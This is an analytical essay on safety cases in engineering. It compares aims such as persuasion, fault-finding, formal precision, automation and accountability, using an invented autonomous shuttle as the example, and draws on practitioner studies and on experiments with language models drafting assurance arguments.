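*The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) describes two levels of risk that NASA has set for its spacecraft crews, the most NASA will tolerate and a long-term target. These levels guide developers on "how safe is safe enough". A safety case for this kind of decision has to show how the system's risk compares with both.

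Suppose the transport authority tolerates at most one serious injury per million shuttle trips and aims for one per ten million, and the developer estimates one per three million. The claim that the shuttle is acceptably safe would then be correct, but before deciding, the authority would also want to know how uncertain the estimate is, what it would take to get closer to the target, and whether a month's delay would be enough. A safety case that covered only acceptability would leave the authority to find this information elsewhere.

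### Who should write it, when and in what form

People who hold these views seldom describe the working arrangements in full, so parts of the following table are inferred from what each purpose requires.

| Purpose | Writer | Timing | Form | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Engineers, with help from specialists in logic | Throughout development, with every step deductive by the end | Explicit premises and steps that software can check | A conclusion does not follow, or nobody considered a serious doubt |
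| Communication | The developer, who revises it after readers' questions | Before each review and after each change | Diagram, table or prose, depending on the reader | People who need the case cannot follow or challenge it |
| Thinking | The engineers who design the system | From the start of design | Working drafts, with doubts and abandoned claims | The writing changes neither the engineers' understanding nor the design |
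| Persuasion | The developer | In time for the assessor's review | A clear, finished document | A competent assessor rejects a safe system, or a careless one accepts an unsafe system |
| Accountability | Whoever makes each decision | When they make it | Dated entries with names | Nobody can later establish who knew what |
| Decision | The developer or an independent analyst | Before managers commit themselves | A short account of the risk, the uncertainty and the options | It arrives too late, or omits something that would have changed the decision |

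### Two verdicts on the shuttle report

Suppose the shuttle's developer finishes building the vehicles and then hires a consultant to write the forty-page report for the transport authority in six weeks. She draws a clear GSN diagram, links each test result to a claim and lists the assumption about through traffic. The assessor follows every step, asks for two more braking tests and recommends approval.

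Someone who thinks a safety case is for persuading an assessor would call this excellent work. The assessor was competent, the reasoning was easy to check, and the extra tests show that he took the review seriously.

Someone who thinks the purpose of a safety case is to help engineers think would consider this one nearly worthless. The design engineers never read the report, and the vehicles would have been identical without it. The consultant defined "safe stop" to match what the finished vehicles already did, so a shuttle may still stop across the hospital's ambulance entrance.

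The two could agree about every sentence in the report and every fact about the shuttle. The person who values persuasion might object that the other is criticising the project, not the document. This is partly right, since one is judging a text and the other the work that produced it. But they would still give the developer different advice about the next vehicle. The person who values persuasion would hire the same consultant again, while the other would have the design engineers start writing the safety case on the first day.

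### Different uses of the term and real disagreements

Some disputes about safety cases are only about what the term covers. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, notes that people often use "safety case" and "safety assurance argumentation" interchangeably. It uses the second term for the argument alone, in the form of a GSN model, and "safety case" for the argument and the documents it refers to. Denney and Pai's notion is broader still and, according to NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), also includes the hazard and risk analysis. Habli and colleagues ask whether simulations of hazards are part of the safety case or an input to it.

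Whether the shuttle's hazard log is part of the safety case may affect a contract or a filing system, but it need not affect safety. Two engineers who disagree about this can still agree on who should keep the log and how often to update it.

The dispute about deduction is also partly about wording. Rushby and Graydon agree that nobody can prove a list of hazards complete, but differ on whether to put the doubt in a premise or in the step from the premise to the conclusion. They also disagree about a factual question, whether formal logic helps enough to justify the effort. Habli and colleagues hypothesise that too much rigour does harm because it complicates communication and hides sources of uncertainty that are hard to formalise. Rushby thinks a formal case with switches for defeaters can serve both of his purposes. Researchers could test these claims by giving reviewers formal and informal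 versions of the same case.

Other disagreements are about what matters most, and no definition or experiment would settle them completely. AI alignment researchers and safety engineers disagree in this way about frontier models, though part of their dispute is about terminology. Automation is a simpler example. Suppose a program generated the entire shuttle case from the design files and test results, the argument was sound, and the assessor accepted it. Someone who wanted only good reasoning or a persuasive document would be satisfied. Someone who wanted a record for accountability would ask which person had judged 400 track runs to be enough, and might find that nobody had. Someone who wanted the work of writing the case to make the engineers think harder about the shuttle would object that the developer had automated that work.

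## Where the aims conflict in principle

Habli and colleagues asked how compatible the claims for safety cases are, whether the schools of thought recommend "incompatible or awkwardly-compatible things", and whether safety cases can do everything at the same time. Part of the answer can be worked out without new experiments, from what each aim requires of the people who write the case.

Two aims can contradict each other, compete or fit together. They contradict each other if serving one better means serving the other worse, however much money is available and however people divide the work. They compete if they only draw on the same time and money. They fit if the developer can split them between different authors, documents or stages of the project. For the shuttle, the test is what its developer could do with unlimited money. If one document could then serve both aims, they were only competing.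 If it would take two documents or two teams, the aims fit once someone separates them. If even separating them would not help, they contradict each other.

All the aims compete a little, since the shuttle's engineers can't run track tests during a week they spend answering the assessor's questions. Habli and colleagues borrow the term "safety energy" for the money and effort that go into safety. They take seriously the rival view that developers would do better to put it into following detailed standards for their field. This competition can make a safety case a poor use of money and effort, but it does not make the claimed benefits incompatible.

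### Persuading an assessor and finding faults

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. One of her objections, as Hawkins reports it, is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because the developer starts by presuming that the system is safe. Suppose the shuttle stopped late in three of its 400 track runs. An engineer who needs the first subclaim to be true will probably look for something wrong with those runs, such as a badly placed dummy, whereas one who is looking for faults will want to make the shuttle stop late again.

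Hawkins accepts that this happens and notes that the inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft found similar weaknesses. Habli and colleagues reject criticisms that assume developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

Hawkins thinks developers can correct the bias by changing how they work, without new notations or software. In his method, developers treat the top claim as something to test, and they raise challenges to each layer of the argument before they write the next. They can respond to a challenge by showing that it is mistaken, changing the system or the argument, adding reasons for confidence in the disputed item, making an argument about how people will operate the system, or setting up monitoring. In his insulin pump example, one challenge is that users might modify the pump, and the developers answer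 it with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof. Another is that the hazard log omits allergic reactions to the pump's materials, a hazard known from experience with earlier pumps. The developers add the hazard to the log and a new claim to the argument, which they will have to support.

Robin Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a stricter method, Assurance 2.0, in which nobody can treat a safety case as finished while a doubt remains open. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) explain in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* that anyone can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to a claim, a reasoning step or an item of evidence. The doubt can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Until someone investigates it, the claim it affects is marked "unsupported", and so is every claim that depends on that one, up to the top-level claim. If the investigation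 confirms the defeater, the developers have to change the argument, and perhaps the system, or explicitly accept a small remaining risk. If the defeater is a false alarm, they record why.

Their example is an electrician who claims that a new light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. If someone objects that one of them might soon fail, the claim is unsupported until the electrician also provides evidence that the light will last. A more radical approach, eliminative argumentation, starts from the claim that the system is *unsafe* and tries to refute every reason why it might be. Bloomfield and colleagues allow this approach but don't prefer it, and they cite reports of its successful use on real systems, including the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

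Both methods let developers record their doubts, but developers still have to think of the right ones. Bloomfield and colleagues compare the search for defeaters to the search for hazards and leave systematic ways of finding defeaters to a later report. Hawkins asks developers to concentrate on significant challenges, so people who want approval decide which challenges are significant. He relies on independent reviewers to find what developers overlook. So far he has demonstrated his method only on the simplified pump, and he plans to have independent developers assess it on more complex systems.

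Another question is whether the assessor should see the doubts that developers have already resolved. Bloomfield and colleagues quote a colleague's view that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". On this view, the assessor should judge the finished argument without seeing those doubts. But an assessor who has the same doubts may want to know how the developers resolved them. Bloomfield and colleagues' software can hide or show the doubts, which are called defeaters, and Hawkins similarly proposes keeping the challenges in a separate view. For the shuttle, the assessor could first read the argument without the challenges, write down any doubts, and then open the other view to see which of them the engineers had already considered.

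An invented calculation shows how much the search for faults affects the value of a persuasive case. Suppose an assessor starts with a belief of 0.5 that the shuttle is safe, and then reads a case that looks sound. Suppose also that the developer's way of working produces a sound-looking case for 95% of safe systems and 70% of unsafe ones, because the writers are good at explaining problems away. By Bayes' rule, the assessor's belief should become

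P(safe | looks sound) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.5) ≈ 0.58

Now suppose the developer has people who search hard for faults. They occasionally find fault with a safe system, so only 90% of safe systems get a sound-looking case, but so do only 20% of unsafe ones. The belief should then become

P(safe | looks sound) = (0.90 × 0.5) / (0.90 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82

The difference comes almost entirely from the unsafe systems. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for single items of evidence, using a measure named after the statistician I. J. Good:

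log [P(evidence | claim is true) / P(evidence | claim is false)]

If we treat the whole case as the evidence, the ratio inside the brackets is about 1.4 for the developer who explains problems away and 4.5 for the one who searches for faults. A ratio of 1, whose logarithm is zero, would mean that the assessor learned nothing from the case. Bloomfield and colleagues think people should ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false, but don't have to put numbers into the formula.

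The same invented figures show why a developer might still prefer the weaker method, explaining problems away. If half of 1,000 systems are safe, that method produces 825 cases that look sound (475 for safe systems and 350 for unsafe ones), while searching for faults produces only 550 (450 and 100). An assessor who can tell how the developer worked will give more weight to a case produced by searching for faults. If the assessor sees only the finished document, the developer gets no credit for the effort of searching.

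What the developer does after finding a fault also matters. If the engineers fix the shuttle, more of the systems that reach the assessor will be safe, but if they only rewrite the document, the case becomes less informative with each rewrite. Suppose each version has an independent chance of looking sound, and the developer tries up to three times. Almost every safe system will then get a sound-looking case, but so will 49% of the unsafe ones (1 − 0.8³), and the assessor's belief should rise to only about 0.67.

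Persuasion and fault-finding are therefore compatible if different people do them, or the same people do them at different stages, and if the assessor can check that someone did look for faults. They conflict when one person has to do both in one document with a deadline for approval. The shuttle's consultant was in this position, because any fault she found would have delayed her report.

### Precision and readability

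Formal logic makes an argument precise, but some readers may be unable to follow it. Graydon and Rushby disagree about whether the precision is worth that risk, but they do not always have the same kind of formality in mind. Graydon distinguishes three kinds: strict rules about which elements of an argument may connect to which, symbols in place of ordinary words, and deductive steps, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion. Graydon's worry about the audience applies mainly to symbols, since a deductive argument can be written in words anyone can read, such as "All men are mortal, and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal."

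His other main objection is that checking the form of an argument misses many of its mistakes. He gives a short computer program according to which banks are next to rivers, the Desert Bank is a bank, and the Desert Bank is therefore next to a river. The program runs correctly, but "bank" has two meanings. The shuttle's safety case could contain the same mistake:

- The doors may unlock whenever the shuttle is at a stop.
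- Emergency braking brings the shuttle to a stop.
- Therefore the doors may unlock after emergency braking.

In the first line, "stop" means a place where passengers get off, and in the second it means a standstill. If the engineers had used one symbol for both meanings, a proof checker would accept the argument, and passengers could step out into the middle of the road.

Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, does not claim that software can catch this. He wants to formalise only the parts of the argument that are suited to it and leave the rest to experts. In a small example with three hazards, he wrote each expert judgement as a premise that a particular document was good enough. The proof checker verified the argument in seconds and listed every judgement the conclusion depended on.

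His argument for this depends on the size of real safety cases. He asks readers how confident they are that a human reviewer would notice a small change to a sound case that meant the conclusion no longer followed. In his own work, theorem provers have repeatedly found flaws in arguments he considered obvious. Leaving the logic to software would also save experts' time for questions only they can answer.

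Rushby and Graydon both cite a study by William Greenwell and colleagues, who found 45 instances of fallacious reasoning in three real safety arguments. Rushby cites it to show that concern about flawed arguments is more than speculation, while Graydon examines the kinds of flaw. In 16 instances the reasons did not suit the claim, and 10 involved ambiguous language. None of the seven kinds of fallacy was strictly a matter of logical form, so a proof checker would not necessarily have helped with any of them. This makes the study much weaker as support for formalisation. But three arguments are a small sample, and Graydon acknowledges that nobody knows how often human reviewers miss mistaken logic. Rushby also says he does not know whether such mistakes are a real threat, and calls for experiments.

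Rushby and Graydon also disagree about how people should review the premises. Rushby thinks that once software has checked the logic, reviewers can concentrate on each item of evidence in isolation. Graydon considers this unsafe, because a premise may look fine until someone sees what it supports. His example is a program's running time, measured on the false assumption that nothing ever interrupts it. For the shuttle, it could be a braking distance measured on a dry track. The measurement is accurate, so a reviewer who looked only at the test report would approve it without seeing that the claim it supports also covers rainy days. Rushby could reply that the premise should have stated "on a dry road", and that the checker would then have exposed the gap, but this works only if somebody thought of rain when writing the premise.

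Rushby's later work with Bloomfield keeps the deductive steps but drops most of the symbols. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes arguments in ordinary language that use only five kinds of step, such as splitting a claim into parts or replacing a vague claim with an exact one. Bloomfield and Rushby say that rigour makes cases more straightforward because it reduces the "bewilderment of choice" that writers face. That may well be true for writers, and readers have less to learn with five kinds of step than if each argument used its own pattern of reasoning, but this does not show that a bus company's operations manager will understand the result.

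Some changes improve both precision and readability. Hawkins complains that safety cases often mix reasons why a hazard is under control with reasons to trust the evidence, such as the qualifications of the people who ran the tests. In his method, the central argument contains only claims about what directly causes or prevents a hazard. The reasons for trust go into separate arguments, with a marker showing where each applies. The shuttle's assessor could then follow the reasoning about braking without reading about the calibration of the track instruments, and look up the calibration if he doubted a result.

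Precision and readability conflict only if every reader has to use the same version. The shuttle's engineers could keep a formal version for checking and give the operator a prose one. But the two might diverge, and the operator would then act on the one that nobody had checked. For example, an engineer might correct the permitted speed near the hospital in the formal version and forget to change it in the prose one. Someone who can read both versions has to compare them after every change. Graydon's test is whether formalisation prevents more mistakes than it causes among readers who can no longer follow the argument.

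### Automation and understanding

The conflict between automation and understanding is harder to resolve by dividing the work, because understanding may come from doing the work. In a conference talk, *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… ..would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) distinguishes two ways people struggle with safety cases. Sometimes they produce a good case *because* they struggled, since the effort made them understand the system. At other times they produce a good case *despite* struggling with work such as managing large documents. Automating document management saves time, but automating the effort to understand the system may remove the reason for writing a safety case. He also describes people who struggle and still produce a bad case, some of whom might benefit from any help they can get.

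Software was generating safety arguments before large language models existed. Three papers from 2009 to 2012 in Graydon's survey describe software that turned mathematical proofs about programs into safety arguments. Its developers admitted that direct conversion was "far from satisfactory", because proofs contain too much detail for readers. By 2012 they were generating only the parts about software and joining them to arguments that people had written.

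Bloomfield and his collaborators use a different kind of tool, which assembles an argument from reusable pieces of reasoning that they call theories. The user supplies a top claim, a description of the system and the available evidence, and the software builds the structure between them. It can also produce every version that meets a given condition, select the cheapest or simplest, and identify evidence that the argument never uses. Reviewers would then concentrate on whether each theory is valid and applies to the system. Bloomfield calls the rest "knitting", but he warns that people may find the theories hard to understand.

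Such tools need claims in a form that software can process, so Bloomfield tested whether a language model could convert them to that form. He had Google's Gemini Pro reduce 285 anonymised claims from real safety cases to a subject, a verb and an object each. The model then turned the results back into English for comparison with the originals. In 101 cases the two versions matched, and in 148 they differed slightly but meant the same. In the other 36, about 13%, the model had changed or lost some of the meaning. For example, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities", and one claim lost the words "necessary to support safe operations".

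An error rate of 13% is high for a safety case, especially since the model tended to drop qualifiers. The shuttle's claims depend on qualifiers such as "in daylight" and "while the loop stays closed to through traffic". Translating back into English does not catch every error. Bloomfield describes a phrase about a threat assessment that has no verb, so the model has to supply one. If it wrongly chose "is adequate" instead of "is performed", the English version would repeat the mistake. The models available in March 2025 are now well behind the best, so the error rate may be much lower today. Bloomfield expected better instructions and some filtering of the input to reduce it.

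He also had ChatGPT and Gemini Pro extract claims from a project report and look for defeaters. Both found similar core risks, such as faulty tools, incomplete requirements and human error, and each found some that the other missed. Neither found the defeater he considered most important, though they did find its general class. He thought the exchange helped him understand the case, partly because he had to clarify his questions. But he found it "somewhat addictive", and warned that searching for defeaters in this way "can displace actual thinking effort".

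To estimate how many defeaters both models had missed, Bloomfield borrowed a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch and tag some fish, release them, then catch another batch and count how many have tags. In an invented example for the shuttle, one model lists 30 defeaters, another lists 28, and 21 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 28 / 21 = 40, and since the two lists contain 37 different defeaters, about three remain undiscovered. From his own lists, he estimated about 70 defeaters in all, or about 30 if he counted only the most important. He calls this speculation. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but models trained on much the same text will tend to find and miss the same defeaters, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

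These preliminary experiments measured the models' output and did not test the engineers' understanding. A more accurate model would make fewer translation errors, but it could still displace the engineers' own thinking. It might even displace more of it, because people tend to check a tool less carefully once it has proved reliable.

Suppose a language model drafts the whole shuttle case, including a note that a stranded shuttle might block the hospital's ambulance entrance. The engineers add the reserve battery, and the shuttle is as safe in this respect as if one of them had thought of the problem. But nobody has had to work out what "safe stop" means on this loop. If the hospital moves its entrance two years later, an engineer who only accepted the model's note may be less likely to remember why the definition mattered than one who had struggled with it.

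Automation and understanding are compatible for routine work, such as checking cross-references or finding evidence not used in the argument. They conflict where engineers learn by making judgements themselves, because automating those judgements removes the chance to learn. A sensible compromise for the shuttle is to have the engineers list hazards and doubts first, then ask a model what they missed. This saves less time, since the engineers still do the slow part. It also depends on discipline, because an engineer short of time can ask the model first and no one will be able to tell.

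### Predictable approval, candour and updates

Developers want both freedom to choose their methods and quick, predictable approval. Standards allow less freedom, but Rushby notes that they incorporate long experience and set a floor that makes systems very likely to be adequately safe. Safety cases have no such floor. An experienced practitioner told Rushby he feared that regulators without a strong safety culture would accept almost any safety case after probing a few minor details.

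For any one part of the shuttle, freedom and predictability largely conflict. The developer cannot choose a new way to show that the driving software is safe and also know in advance that the authority will accept it. Reviews at agreed stages reduce the uncertainty, and Hawkins expects his method to make late and expensive surprises less likely. Bloomfield and Rushby's reusable theories are another compromise, especially if regulators approve them in advance, but each approved theory then works somewhat like a standard. The developer can also mix the two approaches, as Winstead suggests, by following a standard for the doors and making an argument for the driving software. But different people may then assess the two parts, and neither may notice that the door controller treats an emergency stop as an arrival.

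Candour can conflict with legal protection. If the shuttle's engineers record a doubt about whether the sensors will detect a child behind a parked van, and then record tests that resolve it, the file helps to show that they took care. But if a child is hurt while the doubt is still open, the file is evidence that they knew of the danger. A cautious lawyer might advise them to write down only doubts they can answer, which would discourage the search for faults that gives the safety case its value. The two aims contradict each other when doubts are unresolved, and keeping the file private does not help if a court can demand it. The law could bar the use of such records in court, but injured passengers would then lose evidence they may need.

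Commercial secrecy is easier to reconcile with candour, because the developer can give the regulator the full case and the public a summary. Passengers then have to trust that the summary is fair. Secrecy also hinders research. Habli and colleagues list the lack of public examples and the inability to share data among the reasons why nobody has properly evaluated safety cases. Keeping a case secret may protect a real trade secret, but it also prevents other developers from learning from the developer's mistakes.

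Approving a safety case on a set date and keeping it up to date also have different requirements. The transport authority needs a fixed text in March so that everyone knows what it approved, but the operator needs a case that changes as road conditions change. Hawkins's method continues after approval, with regular reviews and monitoring for evidence against the case. If such evidence appears, the operator may have to restrict or stop the service while engineers work out what it means.

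If the claim is narrow enough, this is compatible with Rushby's requirement that no credible new information would change the finished argument's conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a new type of aircraft initially needs assurance only for the first few aircraft and the first few months, after which experience can support a claim covering a longer period. The shuttle's developer could similarly claim only that the shuttle is safe for six months on the loop as it is now. The authority would have a firm basis for its decision but would have to decide again in six months.

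### All the aims at once

Suppose the transport authority asks the shuttle's developer for a safety case that serves all these aims. For each pair of aims, the table shows how they relate, the most reasonable arrangement for the shuttle, and the drawbacks of that arrangement.

| Aims | Relation | Arrangement for the shuttle | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading the assessor and finding faults | Fit if split between people and stages; contradict for one writer with a deadline | Design engineers write the working case, an outside engineer attacks it, and the assessor can see the record | A second set of people, and delays when they find something |
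| Precision and readability | Fit if split between documents | A formal version for checking, and prose for the operator | Someone must compare the versions after every change |
| Automation and understanding | Fit for routine work; contradict for judgements that teach the engineers something | Engineers list hazards and doubts before they consult a language model | Much of the time that automation would have saved |
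| Freedom of method and predictable approval | Contradict for any one part; fit if split between parts | A standard for the doors, an argument for the driving software, and early reviews | Someone must check how the parts interact |
| Legal protection and candour | Fit for doubts that the engineers resolve; contradict for those they leave open | Record every doubt, with a date for resolving it | Greater legal exposure for the developer |
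| Commercial secrecy and public candour | Fit if split between documents | The full case for the authority, a summary for passengers | Passengers must trust the authority's reading |
| A decision on one date and a current case | Fit if split between stages | A dated report for each decision, and a working case that changes | Repeated reviews, and confusion if people use the wrong version |

Most of the pairs of aims can be reconciled, at least in part, but nearly every separation needs more people or more documents, which must be funded from the same budget. Suppose the consultant's single report took 30 working days. In an invented budget for the separate arrangement, the design engineers spend 50 days on the working case, the outside engineer spends 20 days challenging it, and the formal version takes 15. The operator's manual takes ten days, the public summary five, and checking that all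 the versions agree another ten. The total is 110 days, 80 more than the single report. If a day of track testing costs the same as a day of this work and the crew manages ten runs a day, the developer could have bought 800 more runs instead, twice as many as the whole case contains.

The separations also make some changes harder. When the roadworks divert traffic onto the loop, the engineers have to correct the working case and the formal version, warn the operator, revise the public summary and ask the authority whether its approval still holds. With a single report, they would have had only one document to correct, though the consultant who wrote it had left and the operator's staff may never have read it.

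A small company might reasonably decide it cannot afford all this. It could drop the formal version first, since the shuttle case is short enough for a person to follow and the benefit of formalisation is still unproven. Cutting the outside engineer would save 20 days, but the assessor would have less reason to believe a case that looked sound. More testing might not make up for less work on the argument, since none of the 800 runs on a closed track would have shown that a stranded shuttle can block the ambulance entrance.

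## What practitioners report in interviews and reviews

Whether the shuttle's developer should pay for the extra 80 days depends on how much safety cases help in practice. Most of the evidence comes from people who write and assess them. Rinehart and colleagues reached a verdict on each of their seven claims from case studies and interviews with experts, and Winstead summarised the verdicts in his presentation to the International Council on Systems Engineering, a professional body:

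| Claim | Verdict, in Winstead's summary |
|---|---|
| Success where the method is suitable | Well founded, historically and by expert consensus |
| More comprehensive than conventional methods alone | Easy to substantiate |
| Better allocation of responsibility | Appears well backed |
| Better-organised information | True with caveats, because the rigour that is often necessary makes a case less accessible |
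| An answer to modern certification challenges | Largely well supported, especially for complex and innovative systems |
| An efficient path to certification | Maybe, once an organisation has experience |
| A way to establish due diligence | Appears well founded |

Five of the verdicts are favourable and two are more cautious. But the first verdict depends partly on expert consensus, and experts on safety cases have often spent much of their careers on them. Winstead's summary also doesn't estimate the size of the benefits. A developer can learn from it that an assurance case probably helps to allocate responsibility, but not how many days of work this is worth.

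### Communication and clearer thinking

For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Jinghui Cheng and colleagues invited 39 practitioners and six academics who had written industrial cases. Nine accepted: two software developers, two safety analysts, a research engineer, two assessors from a US federal certifying agency and two university researchers. They had six to 25 years of experience, in fields including cars, railways, medical devices and aircraft.

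The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered why people used safety cases, what they gained and what difficulties they met. Two researchers sorted the answers into themes and a third repeated the sorting independently. The team dropped any theme where the results did not agree well enough. Participants then rated the importance of each remaining benefit and difficulty from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important).

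| Benefit | Who raised it in the interviews | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating the safety argument | Seven of the nine | 3.86 |
| Thinking about safety more rigorously | Both software developers and a safety analyst | 3.86 |
| Arguing for the safety of a new kind of system | The two people with most experience of safety cases | 3.71 |
| Diagrams that are easy to understand | Four, including an assessor and a safety analyst | 3.14 |

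Only seven people seem to have rated the benefits, since nine whole-number ratings cannot average 3.86 but seven ratings that add up to 27 can. An average of 3.71 would then be a total of 26, which puts the third benefit one point behind the first two. One person's rating could account for that gap, so it is too small to rank the three, though the ratings give some reason to put the diagrams last.

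Who raised each benefit is more informative. One assessor described a safety case as a way for manufacturers to present their design work to someone who knows nothing about it and convince that person that it is safe and effective. When something is wrong, the assessor can explain the problem more exactly, so the manufacturer understands what the regulator wants. An assessor is well placed to notice this benefit because it comes from reading the case.

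None of the three people who said that safety cases improve their thinking was an assessor or an academic. The analyst among them said that documenting an argument makes him notice his assumptions and ask whether there is evidence for them. The shuttle's engineer did the same when she asked what "safe stop" meant. An assessor sees only the finished case and can't easily tell whether writing it changed anyone's mind, which may be why neither assessor raised this benefit. The others did not dismiss it when asked, though. Even if all three had rated it 5, the others' ratings would have to average 3.

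*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reports that safety cases help companies communicate with each other. It draws lessons from six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. Experts on each industry reviewed its literature in early 2011, and two other experts checked each review. People from industry and healthcare discussed the findings at a workshop. The paper acknowledges that such quick reviews can miss information and introduce bias. Kelly and Habli, who co-wrote it, have both worked on safety case methods for years, so its many criticisms of safety cases are more credible than its praise.

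Sujan and colleagues give the example of the privatisation of British railways in the 1990s, which divided one organisation into many. The company in charge of the tracks had to review and approve the train operators' safety cases. They think this requirement may have ensured that the companies put enough resources into cooperating. Critics could reply that the companies only needed the arrangement because privatisation had split up the railway.

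### Size, skill and cost

Cheng and colleagues' participants rated navigating a large safety case, especially one presented as a diagram, as the most important difficulty. An assessor who found diagrams easy to understand was talking about a high-level overview. The safety analyst liked GSN because it has so few symbols, but said he uses it "in small amounts" and puts text and tables around it. Five of the nine participants recommended doing this. The shuttle's diagram, with three subclaims, would be easy to follow, but one with 3,000 might not be. The participants' enthusiasm for diagrams is therefore compatible with Rinehart and colleagues' caveat about accessibility.

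Safety cases written in prose can also be too long. Sujan and colleagues found that safety reports in the petrochemical industry often run to several hundred pages, because operators have to demonstrate that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. In aviation, readers need to understand the system's design and operation to follow most safety cases, and the report alone can't fully explain these. Some carmakers' cases repeated information available elsewhere.

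Participants in the interviews rated managing change as the second most important difficulty. When the software's requirements change, the safety case may have to change too, but engineers had no effective way to keep the two consistent. Participants ranked the skill needed to write a convincing argument third. Six of the nine recommended looking for software tools despite their limitations, and both assessors found that cases written with such tools were usually easier to review. The tools may be the reason, but manufacturers who buy them may also be more careful in the first place.

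The need for skill helps explain the doubts about efficiency. If safety cases save effort only once an organisation has experience, beginners will spend more effort on them, and a company that makes a single model of shuttle may never gain enough experience to save any. Experience also spreads slowly. Cheng and colleagues' participants said that secrecy leaves engineers with few real examples to learn from. According to Sujan and colleagues, inexperience among companies and regulators can lead to overly complex, unfocused cases.

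But experience doesn't guarantee good safety cases. British nuclear operators have had to write them for longer than anyone else, and have detailed guidance from their regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR looks for eight qualities in a safety case, including that it is intelligible, valid and complete, and has found common shortcomings in all eight.

### Who does the work

The claim that safety cases improve the allocation of responsibility "appears well backed" for legal duties. But Sujan and colleagues describe how organisations can hold these duties without thinking through the risks themselves. A chemical plant operator, for example, might hire a consultancy to write a standard report, and its own staff would hardly review the risks at their site. In defence, people working on some safety cases concentrated on maintaining the argument instead of the system's safety,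 and the finished cases did not influence practice. The Ministry of Defence acted as customer, operator, regulator and owner, sometimes with too little organisational support.

In extreme cases, carmakers produced bulky documents that did little more than comply with the letter of the industry's safety standard. Some people in the industry treated the safety case as a store for the documents the standard required, while others thought it should explain why those documents showed that the remaining risk was acceptable. People who took the first view could consider a case complete even if it contained no argument.

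These examples resemble the shuttle consultant's forty-page report, which the design engineers never read. Seven of Cheng and colleagues' nine participants recommended starting the case early and updating it as the design develops. One analyst's team had done this for an aerospace system, starting the safety case when the system was still a concept and trying to trace every part of the concept and specifications through to a test report. An academic said that writing the case should drive design decisions. Cheng and colleagues add that the safety literature often recommends starting early and involving varied experts, but that people rarely do this. Many of the projects behind the complaints may therefore have used safety cases in a way that proponents would also criticise.

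Not every failure can be blamed on poor practice alone, however. If most organisations write the safety case late and for the regulator, a company that adopts safety cases will probably be tempted to do the same. Safety cases would then improve design mainly in the minority of organisations that resist.

### Judging a finished case

Many participants in Cheng and colleagues' study worried about how to capture uncertainty and establish trust in an argument. Researchers have proposed several ways to quantify confidence. Bayesian belief networks are diagrams that connect the probabilities of related claims, and Dempster-Shafer theory combines evidence while leaving some belief uncommitted. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 also includes a way to estimate confidence.

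Practitioners seem to make little use of these methods for gaining confidence in a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study of 19 practitioners in which Assurance 2.0, Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory were each named by no more than two. The interviewers concluded that there was a gap between the methods in the literature and what practitioners need. They advised researchers to connect the methods to established practice, explain in detail how to apply them, write accessible guidance and confirm that the methods are trustworthy.

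These answers measure how widely a method is used, and a good method may be rare because it is new or hard to learn. But *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also reports significant doubt among practitioners about whether anyone can calculate a reliable absolute probability that a safety case is right. It still applies Assurance 2.0, because the numbers may be useful for comparisons. For the shuttle, this would mean trusting the method to show that the case became stronger after the tests in rain, without believing that confidence rose from exactly 85% to exactly 90%.

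Without accepted methods, much depends on the assessor, and aviation regulators may struggle to find enough reviewers who know the technology. Sujan and colleagues found that criteria for accepting a safety case were poorly defined in many industries and varied considerably from one industry to another. Researchers had worked more on how to write a case than on how to review one. More recently, *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) says that developers of self-driving vehicles have put considerable effort into constructing safety cases, but that systematic ways of evaluating them remain underdeveloped.

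This weakens one of the better-supported benefits, communication between developer and assessor, which is most useful when the assessor knows what to look for and has time to ask questions. The shuttle's assessor might find the diagram clear but still have no agreed basis for deciding whether 400 track runs are enough.

### Gaining one benefit at the expense of another

Better communication is the most widely supported benefit, since experts, engineers, assessors and the industry reviews all report some form of it. Rinehart and colleagues judged that safety cases help with new technology, and the two most experienced participants in Cheng and colleagues' study agreed. Support for clearer thinking comes mainly from people who build or analyse systems, and support for due diligence comes mainly from Rinehart and colleagues' experts and case studies. Nobody reports a gain in efficiency without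 qualifying it.

Cheng and colleagues describe no project in which someone gained one of these benefits by losing another. They asked about benefits and difficulties separately, so a participant would have had to bring up such a trade-off unprompted. The sample was also small, with nine participants. If one in five practitioners had seen such a trade-off and would have mentioned it, there would still be about a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that none of the nine did.

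Some of their answers do point to a conflict. The freedom to make their own argument lets developers use a safety case for a system that no standard covers. Some participants called the same freedom dangerous, because confirmation bias or a conflict of interest may lead a manufacturer to overlook or omit part of the safety problem. The freedom that helps the developer also makes more work for the assessor, who has to find what the developer left out.

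The industry reviews contain clearer examples. In aviation, Sujan and colleagues describe a trade-off between clarity and brevity. In petrochemicals, a safety report should ideally be a living document that records current risks, but the demonstration for the regulator makes it so long that operators may not update it without regulatory pressure. Supporting a decision on one date therefore conflicts with keeping the case current, even in an industry with decades of practice. They also ask whether work on the report sometimes distracts people from running the plant day to day.

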